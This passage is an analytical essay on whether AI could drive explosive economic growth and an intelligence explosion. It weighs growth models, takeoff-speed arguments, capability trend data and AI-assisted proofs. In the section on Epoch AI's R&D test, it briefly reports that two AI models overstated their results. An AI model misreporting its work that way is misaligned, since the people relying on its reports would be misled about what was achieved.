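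But the same table supports Davidson's argument that a bottleneck may take a long time to limit growth, and that growth could be explosive in the meantime. Growth stays at 20% or more for the first five years, and output rises sixfold in ten years. The example also assumes that the number of people on the tenth task stays the same. If everyone who had worked on the other nine could switch to it, its output would rise tenfold, and so would the ceiling. Retraining on that scale would take years, and not everyone would be good at the remaining work.

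The elasticity matters even more. If it is 0.2 instead of 0.5, unlimited output from the nine automated tasks raises total output by only 78%. Charles Jones's recent estimates depend heavily on this number. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports one of his illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour (about half of the economy's inputs) and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives this result with an elasticity of 0.2, but with 0.5 the same automation would double GDP.

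Automating every task would remove this bottleneck, but Aghion and colleagues describe two others that could remain. First, good ideas may run out. AI might be far better at finding them, but it would not change which ones exist to be found. In their model, if AI does all the research while production still needs people, growth explodes only if φ is above zero, and the estimate is −2.1. Second, natural laws limit some essential processes. Computers became about 100 billion times faster after the Second World War, while power stations made only modest gains in efficiency.

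Davidson answers that AI researchers could also find ways to automate production, which would restore the full loop. He adds that φ is about 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, so the industries that build AI workers might not face such strict limits. This makes rapid growth in the number of AI workers more plausible, but those workers would still need energy, materials and somewhere to run experiments.

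The dispute is therefore about whether some essential work will still need people for decades. Past data can't settle this, because people have always been necessary for something. Davidson thinks people might keep doing a few tasks because customers prefer a human priest, athlete or carer. He doubts that this preference alone would hold back world output, since a single group without it could keep increasing its output.

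### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year and listed what should happen beforehand, so that one can look for signs of it rather than argue about the final state of the economy. In his simulation, the labour force is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 1.25. Growth takes about seventy years to go "off the charts". Wages also soar, because output grows enough to outweigh workers' shrinking share of it.

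He applied six tests to American data that ended in about 2015.

| What the test measures | What an approaching singularity requires | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|---|
| How easily capital replaces labour | An elasticity above 1 | Unclear, since the estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | A rising rate | Failed |
| Capital's share of income | A rising share | Passed, but about 100 years away |
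| Capital compared with output | A ratio that rises ever faster | Failed |
| Information technology's share of all capital | A rising share | Passed, but more than 100 years away |
| Productivity in other industries | Rapid gains from better computers, even if official figures undervalue the computers | Failed |

In the version published in 2021, five of the seven tests are evidence against a singularity. Nordhaus's estimate that a singularity is a century or more away assumes that recent trends continue at the same pace. For example, capital's share had risen by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and growth in the simulation passes 20% once that share exceeds 80%. But a singularity would make these trends speed up, so the estimated date could be much too late.

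Two of the tests look somewhat more favourable on newer figures. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour's share of business income fell to about 54% in 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Capital's share is therefore about 46%, and at Nordhaus's rate it would reach 80% in a little over seventy years, still close to 2100. Companies have also invested heavily in data centres, which should have raised information technology's share of capital. Neither change is specific to AI, because capital's share can rise with higher profits or housing costs, and a data centre counts as capital even if it is half unused.

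The productivity test is harder to pass by chance. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) puts average growth in American output per hour at 2.3% a year between 1947 and 2007. Productivity growth in 2025 was between 2 and 3%, faster than in most of the 2010s but ordinary by post-war standards. Davidson took Nordhaus's results as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, but not against it between 2050 and 2100. That seems reasonable, since these tests can detect only an acceleration that has already started.

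### Models and surveys of 2025 and 2026

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) have since tried to measure how much automation contributed to past growth. They found that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than the people whose tasks they might take over. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth that followed. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

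They then ran the same model forward on two assumptions. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of automation across American business, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, and incomes become infinite in about 2060. The economy accelerates in both cases, because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but growth becomes explosive only when machines take over the last essential tasks.

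An earlier draft, quoted in Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), gave similarly modest figures, with output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Coey attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes the AI researchers' case against Jones. Jones assumes that firms automate about 2% of the remaining tasks each year, and that the elasticity is 0.2. The low elasticity causes nearly all the delay, but it would stop mattering once AI could do the remaining tasks too. Jones's forecast therefore depends on his assumption that a long tail of tasks will stay difficult for AI, as it did for earlier machines.

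Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, describes a loop closer to Davidson's. Investors buy computing power, which together with better algorithms determines what share of tasks AI can do. The extra output pays for more computing power. Many versions of the model produce explosive growth, even before AI can do every task. The standard settings imply that investors should already be spending many times as much on AI as they do. Investors may be too cautious, but the model may also leave out good reasons for caution, such as the risk of too little demand for a new generation of chips.

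In June 2025, Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas charted several possible futures for American output per person. In the most ordinary ones, it continues on its old trend or grows a few tenths of a percentage point faster for ten years. In the extreme ones, it shoots upwards in a benign singularity or drops to zero because humans go extinct. The chart does not estimate how likely each future is, but Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for giving either extreme much weight.

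Other economists have forecast only the next ten years. Jones and Tonetti cite work by Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of Acemoglu's figures and got 0.7 points. The difference matters for a government budget, but both estimates are tiny compared with Cotra's threshold.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of economists, AI specialists and forecasters with good records. The economists typically expected AI to become much more capable but growth to stay near its historical range. Even when asked to assume rapid progress in AI, they typically forecast growth of a few per cent a year. These answers are better evidence than those in Davidson's older survey, because the respondents were explicitly considering advanced AI. The respondents could still share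 a mistake, as the leading economists of the early industrial revolution did.

### Whether a break would show yet

The main figures show no break in the growth trend so far. World output grew by a little over 3% in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund. In August 2026 Conversable Economist still described 2% a year as a good summary of American income growth since 1870. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the rate for long. Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, yet are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

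How much this counts against a break depends on the size of the break. American growth typically varies by about two percentage points from one year to the next. If the old trend is known exactly and each year's variation is independent, detecting a change of x percentage points with reasonable confidence takes about (4/x)² years.

| Rise in the growth rate | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points (Acemoglu) | 1,600 |
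| 0.7 points (Aghion and Bunel) | 33 |
| 2 points | 4 |
| 20 points or more | Less than 1 |

The data rule out explosive growth today, but they provide almost no evidence on whether AI has already added half a percentage point to annual growth, since a good year or two might have other causes. Spending on data centres also adds to output during construction, long before anyone can tell whether the AI inside makes other firms more productive.

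Business use of AI is an earlier but cruder sign. At the end of 2025, fewer than one in five American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI, and the share has risen since. The survey counts a shop that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot the same as a company that has AI do most of its programming. Even universal use would not show that growth was about to explode, since almost every firm uses computers and growth is still about 2%.

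More detailed figures would help show which side is right about bottlenecks. If Jones is right, automated services should become cheaper and take up a smaller share of spending, while wages and prices rise for the work that only people can do. If Davidson's loop is starting, firms should be handing AI the tasks that had seemed hardest to automate, and AI should be raising output at factories, laboratories and power companies as well as software firms. Software makes up only about 2% of the American economy, so even unlimited free software would do little for total output by itself.

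Coey (2025) argues that broad sectors could change radically, and living standards could rise greatly, even if overall growth stagnates. Better health may be the most important example. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-assisted research could give the average person alive today several more decades of healthy life. This would change human life as much as many events that writers have called singularities, but GDP would mainly count what people spent on the treatments and what they produced in the extra years.

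## Whether AI progress itself is continuous

World output shows no break so far, but AI research could speed up well before the economy does. I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect such a speedup in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

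His argument gives a reason to think that machines could keep improving themselves, but not that each improvement would come sooner than the last. Whether the pace increases depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before.

### When each doubling pays for the next

Suppose AI does all AI research, and an AI twice as capable does twice as much research in a month. Researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling of capability takes more research than the one before. A doubling arrives sooner than the last one did if it takes less than twice as much research, and later if it takes more than twice as much. In each row of the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

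| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for the second doubling | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 9.6 months | 4.9 months | 4.5 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2.5 times | 15 months | 29 months | 33 years |

In the top row, growth is hyperbolic, and infinitely many doublings fit into five years. In the bottom row, progress never stops but keeps slowing down.

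The condition becomes stricter if research also needs something that smarter machines don't supply, such as chips for experiments. If doubling an AI's capability makes research only 1.4 times as fast, each doubling must need less than 1.4 times as much research as the last. The AI in the top row would then slow down instead of exploding.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, writes the condition as an equation in which capability A grows by k × A^n a year. The exponent n plays the same role as Sandberg's φ, so capability becomes infinite in finite time if n is above 1. In Kendiukhov's illustration, people do the research until AI matches them, and then AI takes over. AI starts at a hundredth of human ability and doubles every 18 months, so it catches up in ten years. With n equal to 2, capability then becomes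 infinite in just over two years. With n equal to 1.1 and the same growth rate when AI takes over, it would take about 22 years.

Kendiukhov measures capability by processor speed, which is a poor guide to research ability, so these dates are only illustrative. Data from the period when people do all the research can't reveal n, because the researchers' ability hardly changes. Evidence about n can appear only once AI does a noticeable share of the work. Progress should then curve upwards even on a logarithmic scale.

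### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that self-improvement would keep accelerating, partly because good ideas become harder to find. He cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. But transistor density doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more research than the last. If chips had done the research themselves, and doubling their density had doubled the research they did, they would have easily met the feedback condition.

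Thorstad also questions whether better hardware brings a proportional gain in intelligence. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. But this objection depends on the scale used to measure performance. Every 400 points on the chess rating scale multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. The feedback condition concerns how much research a more capable machine gets done, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

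Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If writing code takes half the time of a research project, even instant coding only doubles the project's speed. AI could later take over the rest of the work, but any step it can't speed up would still limit the whole project. Thorstad adds that physical limits must eventually end any explosion. This is true, but ten doublings would make AI a thousand times as capable, and nobody has shown that the limits come sooner.

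### Fast takeoff without a break

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow, rather than fast, if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any past growth in the world economy.

A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. Roodman's fitted curve would count as slow, because a four-year doubling would end about five and a half years before a one-year doubling began. If his exponent B were above 2 instead of 0.55, the first one-year doubling would begin before a four-year doubling had ended, but the curve would still be smooth. Progress could also be discontinuous without a fast takeoff, if one new model leapt years ahead of the trend but progress then resumed at its old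 rate and the economy had decades to adjust.

Yudkowsky argued for a more abrupt takeoff in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The chain reaction died out until a small addition made the pile large enough for it to grow. In the final test, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes.

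The feedback condition has a similar threshold, but crossing it need not be sudden. If each doubling of capability needed 1.9 times as much research as the last, instead of 2.1 times, progress would cross the threshold, but each doubling would take only 5% less time than the one before. A doubling time of 12 months would then take about ten years to halve. The reactor took off quickly because generations of neutrons follow one another in a fraction of a second, while training a new AI model takes weeks or months.

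Yudkowsky also points to human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet only humans have built rockets. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. But AI companies look for useful abilities at every step, so they should build and sell weaker versions before stronger ones. This fits AI Impacts' suggestion that progress is smoothest where people try hardest. Yudkowsky makes a good point about the test itself, which is that laws and slow-moving industries could keep AI out of much of the economy, so output might barely change before machines far surpassed people.

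### A record score and four months of progress

AI's abilities provide an earlier and more direct test than output. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared two years earlier. It had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

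In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AI Impacts' method gives the size of the jump:

5 points ÷ 14 points a year = 0.36 years, or about four months

If the last record was set two months earlier, subtracting that time leaves the new model about two months ahead of the trend. If that record had stood for more than four months, there was no jump. A jump of ten years, the smallest that AI Impacts counted, would need a gain of 140 points. Just over a week after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

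The arrival of reasoning models was a larger change. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-4o a score of 127 and o3, released 11 months later, a score of 149. At the old trend of 6 points a year, that 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years, so o3 was almost three years ahead of trend. But OpenAI released other reasoning models in between, and the trend stayed steeper afterwards, so this was mainly a growth break, not a single leap.

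### Longer tasks, shorter doubling times

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

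They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) estimated it at 210 days over the longer run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. The horizon grows about threefold in a year if it doubles every 210 days, and tenfold if it doubles every 110 days. Because the doubling time has shortened, growth has been superexponential so far, as an intelligence explosion would require, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps.

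The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a little over four months of progress at the current pace. An error like that moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

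Equal proportional increases in the time horizon don't always represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had already passed the easier range by March 2025, so it can't explain why doubling times have shortened since then and, if anything, made earlier progress look too fast.

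Real work is a harder test than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from models' index scores. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. A constant ratio would put real work about a year and a half behind the benchmark, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that progress is also slower on everyday research than on the benchmark. His benchmark figures are extrapolations, so the exact ratios deserve less weight than the direction.

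### A sharp break in one company's data

The sharpest break of 2026 is in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models and argued that this measure is key to understanding AI progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

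Nine months at the new rate brings as much progress as five years at the old one. But the old rate may be a poor baseline. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the accumulated improvements. On this account, the break is a delayed catch-up that could have happened without help from AI. The next few models will help distinguish a catch-up from a feedback loop, because a catch-up should soon run out, while a feedback loop should keep loss falling quickly.

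The measure could also be misleading. The sample of unseen code is small, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI's acceleration was between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how the curve is fitted. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

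| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Speed-up | When the pace changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch AI's index | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 times | September 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | Doubled every 210 days | Doubles every 110 days | 1.9 times | Gradually |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fell by 0.022 a year | Falls by 0.156 a year | 7.1 times | February 2026 |

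The index and the loss changed pace at different times because they measure different things. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves this stage out. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, though their index scores differed by 22 points. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that index scores among models with the same loss still rise about half as many points a year as the scores of the best openly available models.

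Conversely, the fall in loss in 2026 produced no visible break in either Epoch AI's index or a similar one from METR. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, which can raise scores without any change in loss. A forecaster would have needed to follow both loss and the index to see the 2024 break in the index's growth and the 2026 break in loss.

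### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The shape of a curve can't show what caused it, so METR examined confidential data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities have advanced at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

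The public figures fit two descriptions of the same progress. Mowshowitz writes that if one counts only released models, there may have been a level jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same slope before and after. If one also counts unreleased models, it looks like a growth break, meaning a lasting change in slope. One good training run could cause a level jump, but a growth break needs a lasting cause.

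That cause need not be AI's help with research. The blogger nostalgebraist, commenting on the METR report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that the break of 2024 appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which had a break of similar size about a year later. Each company sped up once, by about two times, and took its turn in the lead, so the best score on the index didn't speed up twice. Anthropic's later break might reflect the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had already made. Each company's scores also seem to follow one straight line before its break and a steeper one after it, whereas an intelligence explosion would make the slope keep rising.

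Tom Davidson accepts that AI has probably sped up research, but treats an explosion as a separate question. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. The strengths of the stages multiply. Suppose a 1% gain in capability adds 2% more labour, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to total research effort, and 1% more effort raises capability by 0.8%. The product is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so each gain produces a smaller one and the loop fades. If 1% more labour added 0.7% to total effort instead, the product would be 1.12 and progress would accelerate.

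Davidson thinks the evidence from Anthropic greatly strengthens the first stage and slightly strengthens the third. The middle stage is the most uncertain. Progress doubled even though the growth of computing power did not speed up, which counts against the view that a shortage of chips cancels out extra labour. But the shortage could still take effect later. Davidson concludes that it "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, which would be another growth break.

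Some improvements also work well only in very large training runs, so researchers can't find or test them with little compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this weakens the loop. He expects the effect to be small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

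Evidence from other companies is less dramatic. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) interprets OpenAI's own report as showing that researchers' use of AI coding tools rose about 900% after July 2026. Lines of code per person rose about eightfold, but experiments per researcher barely increased. If coding took half of a project's time, making it eight times as fast would make the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. A fixed supply of chips could limit experiments even more tightly.

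In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. It attributed an above-trend score for one Gemini 4 model to more computing power and investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who helps lead the company, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are compatible if that help had only just begun to matter, or if it replaced other sources of progress that were running out.

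Epoch AI tested the hardest part of research more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. The test is good evidence that these models couldn't yet replace leading researchers on this kind of problem. They could still speed up research, because it also involves a great deal of coding, debugging and testing, where AI can save time without having original ideas.

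### An S-curve that peaks in 2024

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, forecast a slowdown rather than an explosion. They model the history of AI as a sum of S-curves, one for each wave of technology, and fit the sum to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950. In their fit, the current wave grows fastest in about 2024 and fades around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation starts another. They found similar results for the number of AI papers.

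A sum of S-curves is a sensible way to describe a field that has had two AI winters, but the data can't support the forecast. The observations end in 2023, just before the predicted peak, where an S-curve is hardest to tell from continued growth. They also count systems and papers rather than measure what the systems can do. Companies could release fewer notable models each year while the improvement from each model to the next grew. Measured ability has improved faster since 2024 on both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons, although the forecast implies that the wave should have passed its fastest point by then.

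### Jump or threshold: the proofs of autumn 2026

The year's most striking results were in mathematics. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. In early December, according to a headline on Techkoll, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth version of the Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions.

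The number of famous problems solved by AI can jump abruptly even if the systems improve gradually, because a proof is either complete or it isn't, and the count stays at zero until a system is good enough to finish one. For example, if a proof needs 200 steps in a row and a model has the same independent chance of getting each step right, raising that chance from 95% to 99% raises the probability of a complete proof from about 0.004% to 13%.

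| Chance of an error at each step | Chance of completing the proof |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 82% |

A steady fall in the error rate turns near-certain failure into likely success. Making many attempts also helps if a computer can check which one is correct. At the 5% error rate, 10,000 independent attempts would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one complete proof. The Navier–Stokes result took 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, equivalent to about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. As with the Paris Gun, part of the jump may reflect how much someone was willing to spend.

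Progress in the preceding years also looks more gradual than sudden. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, and both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold in 2025. By early 2022, Christiano had given AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky had given it at least 16%. The result slightly favours Yudkowsky. It shows that progress was faster than either man thought likely, but not that it came in a single jump.

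In November Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of the harder Navier–Stokes case, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. This suggests that several systems were approaching the threshold together, since other companies should have taken a long time to match an isolated breakthrough. The evidence is weaker if the pair's effort and OpenAI's were connected. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the pair's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

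The proofs could still reflect a real jump in ability. gw guesses that the model behind OpenAI's proof was GPT-6.2 Astra or a close relative, which would place it after the break in pretraining loss. But the general capability indices showed no matching break, so a threshold, a faster trend and heavy spending together explain the proofs better than a sudden jump does.

Forecasters could not have predicted which problems AI would solve, or when, even from a smooth trend. Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. To distinguish a sudden jump in ability from steady progress that crosses a threshold, researchers would need to test successive models on a fixed set of unsolved problems and score each model's partial progress. A list of finished proofs isn't enough, because it leaves out the near misses.
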